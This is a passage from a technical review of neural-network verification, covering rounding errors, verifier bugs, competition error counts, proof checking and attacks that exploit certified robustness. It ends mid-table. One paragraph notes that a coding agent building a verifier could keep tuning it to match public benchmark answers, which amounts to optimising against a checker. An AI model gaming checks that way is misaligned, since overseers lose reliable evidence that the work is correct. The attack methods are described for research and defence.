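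A fixed-point version of the network closes the gap between the verified network and the deployed one on any machine that stays within the error limit. But the coarser numbers can reduce accuracy, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was much less research on training and verifying such networks. A certificate for the original floating-point network doesn't automatically carry over, so the verifier has to check the fixed-point version.

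### Verifying the program that runs

Another option is to verify the network's actual code. Software verifiers, which engineers use to find bugs in C programs, can model every rounding step in the order the code specifies. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 small verification problems, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per problem.

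On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. The tools averaged 42% correct answers on single layers, but below 10% in every category of complete networks. They averaged 3% on the control networks taken from the verification competition, which have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons.

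ESBMC's 2025 version answered 231 problems correctly and ten incorrectly. The 2026 version made no errors but answered only 114. A correct proof of this kind would apply to the C program but might not apply to the same network running on a graphics chip.

Murray's certifier takes much less computation because it bounds the total effect of rounding instead of following each step. It certifies an image if

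computed margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ limits the error at any other input within the radius. Both are necessary, because the computed margin at the image may be too high, while the one at a nearby input may be too low. Suppose the computed margin is 0.50, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3. Moving the input can lower the margin by 0.45, which leaves 0.05. The certificate stands if E₁ and E₂ are 0.01 and 0.02, but not if both are 0.03.

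The certifier computes these limits one layer at a time. If D is the largest possible error entering a layer, the error leaving it is at most αD + β, where α is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error and β is the new rounding error it adds. The limit holds for any order of addition within an ordinary sum. For the networks that Murray altered to produce large rounding errors, the limits are so large that the certifier accepts no images at the standard radii.

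The next table shows certified accuracy with and without the allowance for single-precision rounding. The "measured" version also runs the network in double precision to measure the actual size of the numbers and errors for each image. GPUPoly is an existing verifier that tracks rounding through every product in its analysis. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

| Dataset | Murray, exact | Murray, basic | Murray, measured | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, single precision |
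|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% | 54.54% | 0.69% |

The single-precision figures for GPUPoly come from a version that Murray modified to account for less rounding error than a sound verifier should, so the true drop would be larger. However, all five networks were trained with a method designed for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's certifier, and GPUPoly might do better on networks trained for its own kind of bound. The two tools also cover neighbourhoods of different shapes, so the drop within each tool is more informative than the comparison between them.

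CIFAR-10 loses the most certificates because rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, and its images have larger norms. Its standard radius is also smaller, so the rounding allowance takes up more of the margin that a certificate requires. Network size doesn't explain the losses, since the network for 62 EMNIST classes has the same architecture and loses very few certificates.

Murray's method takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, after a setup calculation of up to about three minutes per network. Neither it nor GPUPoly certifies anything in half precision. Murray's method covers networks made of plain fully connected layers, but it doesn't cover smooth functions such as the sigmoid, or chips that merge several operations into one or add at reduced precision. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, a program that confirms each step of a mathematical proof. The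 Python program that issues the certificates was not checked this way and could still contain coding errors.

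## How often are verifiers wrong, and can their answers be checked?

Verifiers are large programs, and they have bugs unrelated to rounding. In the 2023 edition of the field's annual competition, the team behind α,β-CROWN supplied a set of questions about vision transformers, image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. A rival verifier, Marabou, reported a proof for every question. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver. Zhou and colleagues cite this case as a reason for building SoundnessBench, their test set for verifiers.

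Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people can detect a false proof only by finding a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes competition rules with the same limitation. A verifier looks best on the questions that only it can answer, but nobody can check its answers to those questions.

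### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues got around this by training networks to have counterexamples that they had chosen beforehand. Their method works as follows:

1. Pick a random input and give it a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick a random point near a corner of the box around that input, with every coordinate at least 98% of the way to the edge. This will be the counterexample.
3. Train the network to answer wrongly at that point, using a loss term that reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01.
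4. At the same time, run PGD attacks on the whole box and train the network to answer correctly wherever they land.
5. After training, run much stronger attacks, and keep the question only if they find nothing.

Steps 3 and 4 conflict, so the training needed two adjustments to achieve both. The first was the small target of 0.01. With the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a larger lead, at most 1.2 of the ten counterexamples planted in each network stayed hidden on average. With the small target, the average was between 5.8 and 10, depending on the setting. The second adjustment was to train on the attack results from the last 300 passes through the data. When the network trained only on the latest results, as in ordinary adversarial training, no counterexamples stayed hidden.

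The final set has 26 small networks of nine designs, with inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. Zhou and colleagues planted ten counterexamples in each network and discarded 54 of the 260 resulting questions because an attack succeeded. AutoAttack and a PGD attack with 1,000 random starts of up to 5,000 steps each both failed on the other 206. For two of the networks, the researchers also measured the distance from each planted point to the nearest correctly classified input. This distance averaged 0.00026 in a box of radius 0.5 and 0.00073 in a box of radius 0.2, so an attack would have to land almost exactly on the counterexample.

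These 206 questions are direct evidence that a network can pass strong attacks and still fail the property. On those inputs, accuracy under attack is 100% and true robust accuracy is zero. They are not evidence that ordinary adversarial training produces such inputs, since creating them required a special loss and a long memory of past attacks.

### False proofs from three verifiers

Zhou and colleagues gave each verifier 100 seconds per question. Every proof in this table is false, because each question has a known counterexample:

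| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | two with average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 of 206 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 of 206 | the same two |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 of 206 | the same two |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 of 206 | one with tanh neurons, two vision transformers |
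| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 of 186 | – |
| PyRAT | 0 of 186 | – |

The last two don't support vision transformers, so they faced 20 fewer questions.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the library they use to compute bounds. The library mishandled average pooling, which replaces each small patch of an image with its average. It treated the kernel size (the width of a patch) and the stride (the distance from one patch to the next) as equal, so that patches lie side by side. When the two differed, the library gave wrong bounds without warning.

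A row of three pixels, a, b and c, is enough to show how a mistake of this kind can produce a false proof. Let each pixel range from −1 to 1, and let the patches be two pixels wide with a stride of one. The averages are (a + b)/2 and (b + c)/2, so b counts twice. If the margin is 1.2 minus w times the sum of the averages, then

f = 1.2 − w(a + 2b + c)/2

and its lowest value is 1.2 − 2w. A verifier that mistakenly counted b once would report 1.2 − 1.5w. At w = 0.7, the true minimum is −0.2 and the reported bound is 0.15. The same happens for every w between 0.6 and 0.8.

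The developers of auto_LiRPA fixed the fault after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause is unknown.

SoundnessBench also contains 260 ordinary questions with no planted counterexample. The 2023 version of Marabou claimed to prove all of the ordinary questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none. On the pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT claimed to prove at least 70%, while PyRAT and Marabou proved none. In both cases, the only outward sign of a bug was an implausibly large lead over other tools.

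Passing SoundnessBench is only modest evidence that a verifier is correct. Zhou and colleagues tested the benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately breaking α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, making the input box and the bounds on each layer too narrow. On the four networks they tried, the first false proof appeared only when they had narrowed the bounds by between 26% and 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. Narrowing the box by just over 2% already excludes the planted counterexample, but these networks are probably so hard to verify that the verifiers still couldn't complete a proof. In another test, the verifiers skipped a random share of the cases created by branch and bound, and no false proof appeared until they skipped at least 38%.

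### When agreement means little

When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT gave false proofs for exactly the same ten questions, so checking one's certificates with the other would not have caught any of these errors. Two verifiers that each give a false proof on one question in 100 will both be wrong on only one in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but still on one in 100 if all the errors come from shared code.

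Many of the tools in the 2026 competition share components. SuperSimple, the deliberately basic verifier, also builds on auto_LiRPA. Six of the thirteen tools use Gurobi or offer it as an option, and Marabou's developers suspect Gurobi is the source of their own tool's problem.

PyRAT would have been a better independent check on the pooling networks, but it couldn't prove or disprove any of those properties. It would have returned "unknown", as an independent verifier does for most hard questions that have a correct proof. Manino and colleagues tested software verifiers, which come from another field and have even less in common with neural network verifiers. But these rarely finish on complete networks, and some make many errors.

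### Errors in the 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues list the errors of each tool in the main part of the 2026 competition, which had 3,373 questions. Their count includes cases where a tool reported a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. The tools appear here in order of their final rank:

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
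| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | none listed |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | none listed |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | none listed |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 |

Agate's high total probably includes few false proofs. Its developer, David Shriver, describes it as an early version and reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. The errors fit this explanation, since Agate received 661 penalties on the benchmark of chatbot and medical questions, where other tools found 662 violations. A user would notice this kind of fault by running the network on one of the counterexamples.

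The other totals are harder to interpret because Ladner and colleagues don't separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT made 86 of its errors on the same text benchmark and the other eight on a new version of SoundnessBench. Other tools found counterexamples for all eight, so these errors could be false proofs. The one error by α,β-CROWN was also on SoundnessBench, on a question that no other tool answered. Since no other tool could have refuted a proof, the error was probably an invalid counterexample.

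One error cancels the points from 15 correct answers. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 questions correctly but got the other wrong and scored 440 points, while Vibecheck answered 53 correctly with no errors and scored 530. On the text benchmark, NeuralSAT scored zero because its 86 errors cancelled the points from its 963 correct answers.

The 2026 organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input that violated the property within a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if the property is f > 0 and the minimum of f is 0.00005, one tool could prove the property while another returned the input where f is 0.00005 as a counterexample. Under the new rules, the input must lie exactly within the specified set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software.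 If the output misses a real violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't count against a tool that claimed a proof. This removes most disputes over rounding, though the result in a borderline case could still depend on the computer used.

None of this tests whether a verifier has actually proved a property. SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for the network's most extreme outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer, Sarthak Das, calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The competition still credited it with 204 proved properties and penalised only two of its answers. A verifier with a serious bug could do equally well if most of the properties it was given were true.

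The vision transformer benchmark from 2023 was still in use in 2026, and nobody had found a counterexample for any of its 200 questions. ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, however, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The organisers gave ACT full points, and its answers may all be right. But Marabou's false proofs looked just like this in 2023, and the competition had no way to tell correct proofs from false ones.

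One way to check a verifier is to run it on problems with known answers. Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. Half the puzzles have a solution, which is a counterexample for the network, and half have none. Vibecheck, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly. All of SuperSimple's 14 errors and CORA's only error were on this benchmark. The organisers plan to use known answers for scoring in future.

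The new SoundnessBench has known counterexamples too, but they were less well hidden. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of its 60 questions and Vibecheck for 39. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have given their tool an advantage. Once a verifier finds the counterexample, the question can no longer reveal a bug in its proofs, so the designers of such tests have to hide counterexamples better as attacks improve.

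### A verifier written with AI

Vibecheck came second, answering 3,108 questions to α,β-CROWN's 3,164. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several established verification methods with a solver its developers think may be new, which uses branch and bound and runs on graphics chips.

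The evidence for its correctness comes mainly from the competition. The tool had no listed errors in either part, answered every SAT ReLU puzzle correctly, and no other tool refuted any of its claimed proofs. No tool has a better record, but this evidence has the limits already described.

Coding agents can also overfit a verifier to the competition's benchmarks and earlier results, which are public. An agent can keep changing the verifier until its answers match those of established tools. This is a useful way to find bugs, but it is also optimisation against a checker, and the finished program may still contain errors in features that the public questions don't use. Code written by people can have such errors too. auto_LiRPA's pooling fault went unnoticed until someone built networks whose kernel size and stride differed. New test questions with known answers, kept secret until the competition,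 would provide better evidence that any verifier is correct.

### Proofs that another program can check

A proof-producing verifier outputs a proof along with its answer, so that a much simpler program can check each step. Most of these proofs rely on Farkas' lemma: if a list of linear equations and inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each line by a suitable number and add the results to get an impossible statement, such as 0.5 ≤ 0.

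The two-ReLU network from the start provides a short example. There, h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(x), f = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, and the property is f > 0 for x between −1 and 1. The proof splits the inputs at x = 0. For negative x, a counterexample would have to satisfy all of these:

- −1 − x ≤ 0, because x is at least −1
- x + 1 − h₁ = 0, because the first ReLU is on
- h₂ = 0, because the second ReLU is off
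- h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 − f = 0, by the definition of f
- f ≤ 0, because the property fails

Adding the left-hand sides cancels everything except 0.5, which gives 0.5 ≤ 0. This is impossible, so there is no counterexample on this half. For positive x, the third line becomes h₂ − x = 0 and the first line is unnecessary. The sum is then 1.5 ≤ 0, which is also impossible.

The verifier outputs the split and the multipliers for each half, which here are all 1. The checker confirms that the two halves cover every case, that each ReLU is on or off where the proof claims, and that the sums are impossible. The checker doesn't need to search, so it can be short and simple. It also doesn't rely on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug produces wrong ones, the sum fails to cancel and the checker rejects the proof.

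Rounding usually does little harm here. Suppose slightly inaccurate multipliers leave a total of 0.5 + 0.0001x, which must be zero or less. Since x is at least −1, the total is at least 0.4999, so the checker can still derive a contradiction.

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in 2022. They reported that it worked in almost all their tests on the aircraft-advice networks and took little extra time. Proofs for larger networks can become very large, because every case that branch and bound examines needs its own list of multipliers. A proof with a million cases and a thousand multipliers for each contains a billion numbers. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal. Zhou and colleagues point out that each existing system works with one particular verifier, so it can't test the others.

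The checker is also a program and may have bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, by Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, describes a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. They used the prover to establish that the checker is sound.

Another approach is to prove the verifier itself correct, which removes the need to check each answer. Tobler and colleagues did this for their Lipschitz-based certifier, which Murray later attacked using rounding errors. The proof was practical because the method is simple. A fast verifier such as α,β-CROWN would be far harder to prove correct because it combines many techniques and runs on graphics chips.

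### What a checked proof still leaves to trust

A proof checker guarantees that the conclusion follows from a list of equations, but not that the equations describe the right network. If the faulty version of auto_LiRPA had written out its equations for the pooling layers, a proof based on them could have been valid but described the wrong network. The checker therefore needs to read the network file itself, using code it doesn't share with the verifier.

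The specification raises the same issue. Until 2026, the competition's specification format had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read it, and Ladner and colleagues mention subtle differences in what the tools accepted. A new version has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. This should prevent misunderstandings, but an error in a shared reader would affect every tool that uses it, so comparing those tools' answers would not reveal the error.

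Finally, the proof usually covers only exact arithmetic, which is why Murray could find false certificates from a certifier with a correctness proof.

### Could training exploit a verifier's bug?

No known study has found ordinary certified training exploiting a bug in a verifier. The pooling fault was found on networks trained against attacks, with counterexamples planted on purpose. Marabou's false proofs in 2023 were for networks another team supplied. These bugs affected networks that had never been trained on the faulty verifier's bounds.

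Training on a faulty bound could still make false certificates more common. A bug is more dangerous here than rounding error, because training can follow the gradient of a wrong formula. In the three-pixel example, a correct verifier certifies the network only if w is below 0.6, but the faulty one allows anything below 0.8. If a larger w fits the data better, minimising the faulty loss may push w between 0.6 and 0.8, where every certificate is false.

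The finished network is usually certified with a separate verifier, which gives some protection because a bug only in the training code makes the network worse without making its certificates false. In the 2026 competition's benchmark of certified networks, four tools produced between 6 and 27 proofs each, and no tool refuted any of them. The protection is weaker if training and certification use the same library. It is absent in a counterexample-guided loop that relies on a single verifier both to train the network and to decide when to stop.

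Researchers could measure this risk with the broken verifiers that Zhou and colleagues made. They could train networks on bounds that are deliberately 20% too narrow, certify them with the same faulty code, and count how many certificates an intact verifier or a strong attack refutes. Comparing that count with the one for networks trained on correct bounds would show how many false certificates the training causes beyond those the bug would have produced anyway.

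## Can a network with valid certificates still be fooled?

A certificate guarantees that a network gives the same answer throughout a neighbourhood, but not that the answer is right. The network can therefore still be fooled, even when the verifier is sound and rounding causes no errors. Sometimes a change inside the neighbourhood alters what the image shows, so the answer should change but doesn't. An attacker can also make a change that falls outside the neighbourhood.

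### Changing what the image shows

An ordinary adversarial example looks the same to people but gets a different answer from the network. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the reverse. Take a network f and an image x that it classifies correctly. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image x* that meets three conditions:

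- f(x*) = f(x), so the network's answer stays the same.
- People give x* a different label from x, and still recognise it as one of the classes.
- ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, so the change stays within the perturbation radius.

Without the third condition, any ordinary mistake would count as adversarial. If a network misread one 3 as an 8, that picture would be an adversarial version of every 8.

A certificate for x at radius ε guarantees that the network gives every image within ε of x the same label. To fool the network, an attacker then only has to find an image within that radius that people label differently from x, which doesn't require access to the network.

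Tramèr and colleagues made such images from 100 MNIST test digits. For each one, they searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and size changes. They then moved every pixel of the original towards the match by at most ε. Another version changed as few pixels as possible, by any amount, and altered an average of 26 of the 784 pixels when it succeeded. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

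Forty people labelled the modified digits, which were mixed with an equal number of unmodified ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. They agreed unanimously on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits.

| Change allowed | Automated images with a new label | Hand-made images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |
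| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that Zhang and colleagues had trained with CROWN-IBP, their certified-training method. The network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated images for that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the same as guessing.

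These rates match the shares of images that had not clearly gained a new label, 63% and 12%. The network mostly kept its original answers, as its certificates require. If the hand-edited digits are typical, at least 75% of test images have both a certificate and a neighbour within 0.4 that people label differently. For such an image, the certificate means that the network is wrong somewhere within that distance. Better training can't fix this, because any network that meets the specification there makes the same mistake.

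The problem is smaller but still present at 0.3, a standard radius for MNIST benchmarks. The best network in *CTBENCH* had a certified accuracy of 93.95% at that radius. If people would relabel 26% of digits after careful editing, about a fifth of all test images must have a certificate that covers a different digit. This estimate is rough because it rests on 50 edited digits.

### Robust networks that miss real changes

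*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) shows how rounding every pixel to black or white can make a digit classifier too robust. A grey stroke with a brightness of 0.4 can turn a 1 into a 4, but rounding erases the stroke before the network classifies the image.

They also describe a classifier in which a single flaw causes both kinds of error. It has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. It measures the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and is still almost 100% accurate on random points. Suppose a point on the inner sphere has zeros in the ignored coordinates. Adding 0.83 to one of them moves the point to the outer sphere, because √(1² + 0.83²) = 1.3, but the classifier's answer doesn't change. An attacker can also move a point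 around the outer sphere until enough of its length lies in the ignored coordinates that the classifier wrongly places it on the inner one.

Tramèr and colleagues compared several networks on the automatically generated images that people had relabelled. The table shows how often each network agreed with the new label. Binary-ABS is a classifier by Schott and colleagues that rounds pixels to black or white.

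| Network | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| PGD training with a radius of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The last two columns use only about 21 and 37 images, but the ordinary network did best in every column. Binary-ABS had kept 60% accuracy under attack at 0.4 when the original labels counted as correct.

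Training with a larger radius made the problem worse. Raising the PGD training radius from 0.3 to 0.4 increased accuracy under a PGD attack at 0.4 from 7% to 90%, again measured by the original labels. Over a range of training radii, networks trained with a larger radius agreed with people less often on the relabelled images. These networks are overfitting the checker even though it makes no errors, because they pass more often while becoming less accurate by human judgement.

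### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem comes from measuring changes with a norm that doesn't match human judgement. Suppose that changing 20 pixels by 0.35 turns a particular 3 into a 5, while brightening the whole background by 0.45 leaves it a 3. Under the usual norm, the 5 is closer to the original than the brightened 3 is. A radius of 0.3 leaves out the brightened 3, so a network can meet the specification and still misread that image. A radius of 0.45 includes the brightened 3 but also requires the network to call the 5 a 3. A radius between 0.35 and 0.45 leaves out the brightened 3 and still requires the network to misread the 5.

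A perfect distance measure would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classifying the images. Under such a measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one could classify perfectly by storing one example of each class and picking the nearest.

A radius that is too large is a more serious fault than one that is too small, because the specification then requires the network to misclassify some images. A radius that is too small only leaves some images uncovered by the certificate, and the network may still classify them correctly. So the argument is a good reason to choose radii cautiously, but a weaker reason to abandon norms. Tramèr and colleagues go further, and write that seeking robustness within a norm "may be inherently futile" as a defence against arbitrary adversarial examples.

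Radii for photographs are usually set lower. On CIFAR-10, the usual certified radii are 2/255 and 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on that dataset, and a case in which a change of 16/255 made a photograph of a cat look like a printed shower curtain. This leaves some room above 8/255, but not much.

Training with a small radius may not fully solve the problem. On MNIST, even networks trained with a radius below 0.1 agreed with people on the relabelled images less often than an ordinary network did. Those images lay well outside the training radius, so the specification did not require these errors. Training had made the networks insensitive to changes beyond the radius it covered. This result comes from adversarial training on simple digits and might not hold for certified training on photographs.

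Researchers still commonly treat a larger certified radius as a sign of greater robustness, and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes it that way. This view has a limit that is easier to see with text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) discusses certificates that hold when someone adds words to the end of a harmful request. Adding an instruction not to answer arguably makes the request harmless, and takes only about four tokens (words or parts of words). A certificate that covers many added words would therefore cover requests that should no longer be classified as harmful.

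### Why the test set doesn't reveal it

A network can ignore changes that matter and still have high test accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues explain why using a made-up task, simplified here. Each input has two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and its sign happens to match the label in 99% of the dataset.

A network that uses only the second number has a certified accuracy of 99% at a radius of 0.99, because no change smaller than 1 can flip that number's sign. A network that uses the first number is always right, but its certified accuracy at that radius is zero, because a change of just over 0.5 flips its answer, as it should. Ranking the networks by certified accuracy at this radius would therefore favor the one that uses the wrong number.

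One such feature in MNIST is the number of bright pixels, which is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8 and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel. People would hardly rely on it, but the MNIST digits are all centred and straightened, and the test set contains nothing like the altered images.

Adding variety to the training data helps a little. Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the training digits before applying the PGD attack. This made high robustness at large radii harder to reach, and the networks agreed with people more often. At large radii, they still did worse than an ordinary network.

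### Wrong answers with strong certificates

A deployed classifier may receive an image that someone has already altered, and the certificate covers the neighbourhood of that altered image. Suppose a classifier assigns one class to x > 0 and another to x < 0, and an attacker moves an input of the first class from 0.5 to −0.5. The classifier's answer is now wrong, but it has a valid certificate with a radius of 0.5, the input's distance from the boundary.

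Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an image can be changed to get a strong certificate for a wrong class and still look natural. Their method, the Shadow Attack, sets no fixed limit on the size of a change. Instead, it penalises changes that vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, shift the overall colour or affect red, green and blue differently. The result resembles soft shading, which can be large in the usual norms but hard to notice. Against CROWN-IBP networks, the attack optimises for the wrong certificate using the same interval loss the networks were trained with.

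Ghiasi and colleagues attacked 34 CROWN-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, half of them trained for each radius. Their published error rates give these averages:

| Radius | Networks | Unmodified images with the right label and a certificate | Altered images with a wrong label and a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.45% | 46.11% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.10% | 50.23% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.85% | 33.06% |
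| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.83% | 32.68% |

The altered images received certificates for wrong labels more often than unmodified images received certificates for correct labels. The paper's text gives a success rate of roughly 15% at 2/255, which conflicts with the figures in its table.

Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, whose certificates here cover a straight-line distance. The attack succeeded on every test image that the smoothed classifier gave an answer for, and a version limited to grey shading succeeded on 98.5% of them. At a noise level of 0.5, the altered images had a larger average certified radius than the unmodified ones on CIFAR-10 (0.65 against 0.47) but a smaller one on ImageNet (0.38 against 0.61). The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes, so trying more might have worked better.

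Ghiasi and colleagues judged by eye whether the changes were noticeable and did not report a labelling study like the one by Tramèr and colleagues. They acknowledge that the certificates remain correct. The network gives the same answer for every image within the certified radius of the altered one, and the original image lies outside that radius.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Position* that a certificate can't indicate whether someone has attacked an image. Benchmarks use images whose true labels are known, so a certificate for a correct answer gives a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. In deployment, nobody knows the true label, so the certificate only gives a minimum distance to the nearest image that the network would label differently. The paper also argues that presenting certificates as guarantees risks "security theater".

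A certificate on an altered image offers protection if the attacker stays within the certified radius. Suppose the altered image is certified at ε and the attacker changed the original by at most ε. The original then lies inside the certified neighbourhood, so the network gives both images the same answer, which is wrong only if the network misclassifies the original. This protection depends on the attacker staying within ε, which no verifier can enforce.

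The position paper also responds to the objection that partial protection is better than none, arguing that a misleading guarantee may lead users to neglect other defences. This prediction about user behaviour is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements to support it.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

A certificate can also help an attacker search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, developed an attack that works in two stages:

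1. While the network still gives the original answer, compute the certified radius at the current point and step just beyond it, since no adversarial example can lie closer.
2. Once the answer changes, compute the certified radius at the new point and move back towards the original by slightly less than that. The wrong answer is certain to survive the move. Repeat until the steps become negligible.

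Suppose the original image is at 0, the network's answer changes at 1, and the verifier can certify 60% of the distance to the change. The attack skips everything up to 0.6. If a later step overshoots to 1.5, the certified radius there is 0.3, so the attack can move back almost to 1.2 without the answer changing back. The radius is then 0.12, which allows a move back almost to 1.08.

The main tests of the new attack used ResNet-18 image classifiers with randomized smoothing. The table compares the attack with projected gradient descent (PGD). The last column shows how often the new attack found the smallest change of all the attacks tested, which included up to three others.

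| Dataset | Noise level | Success: new attack, PGD | Median distance: new attack, PGD | New attack smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90%, 91% | 2.02, 2.17 | 73% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97%, 99% | 2.23, 2.62 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91%, 92% | 0.83, 0.92 | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96%, 99% | 1.26, 1.46 | 92% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63%, 82% | 1.14, 2.05 | 84% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52%, 91% | 1.43, 3.42 | 63% |

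The improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is modest, with medians 7% to 15% smaller than PGD's. The ImageNet medians overstate the advantage because they cover only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on fewer images, which were probably the easier ones. For the last entry, the paper's text gives 54% instead of 63%. The new attack was much faster than PGD in every setting. At the lower noise level, it took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 51 for PGD. It also outperformed PGD in a smaller test on an MNIST network with interval certificates.

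The attack does not refute any certificate, because the changes it finds are larger than the certified radius (about 56% larger on CIFAR-10). It is also useful to defenders, because the distance to the nearest counterexample must lie between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack finds.

The attack's designers recommend keeping certificates secret. With randomized smoothing, this also means hiding the vote shares, because anyone who knows them and the noise level can calculate the certified radius. Secrecy helps against an attacker who can only send queries, but not against one who has the network's weights and can run the verifier.

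### Other norms, rotations and patches

A certificate in one norm covers little of another. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a certificate covers changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.031, to every number at once, it includes some images at a straight-line distance of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74 from the original. But an attacker can leave the certified range by changing a single number by more than 0.031, so the certificate covers all changes only up to a straight-line distance of 0.031. In the other direction, a certificate for a straight-line distance of 0.5 covers changes of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, to every number at once.

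*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) measures the consequences and tries to train for several norms together. Its method, CURE, computes a SABR-style loss for each of two neighbourhoods, one limiting the largest change to any number and the other limiting the straight-line distance. The main version, CURE-Scratch, trains on the larger loss, adds a penalty that brings the two sets of output bounds closer together, and mixes in the parts of an ordinary training update that agree with the certified one. CURE-Finetune starts from a network trained for the first neighbourhood and continues training with the same loss and penalty.

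The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. "Total" limits the sum of all the changes, and neither method trained on it directly.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Largest change, 8/255 | Straight-line, 0.5 | Total, 1.0 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
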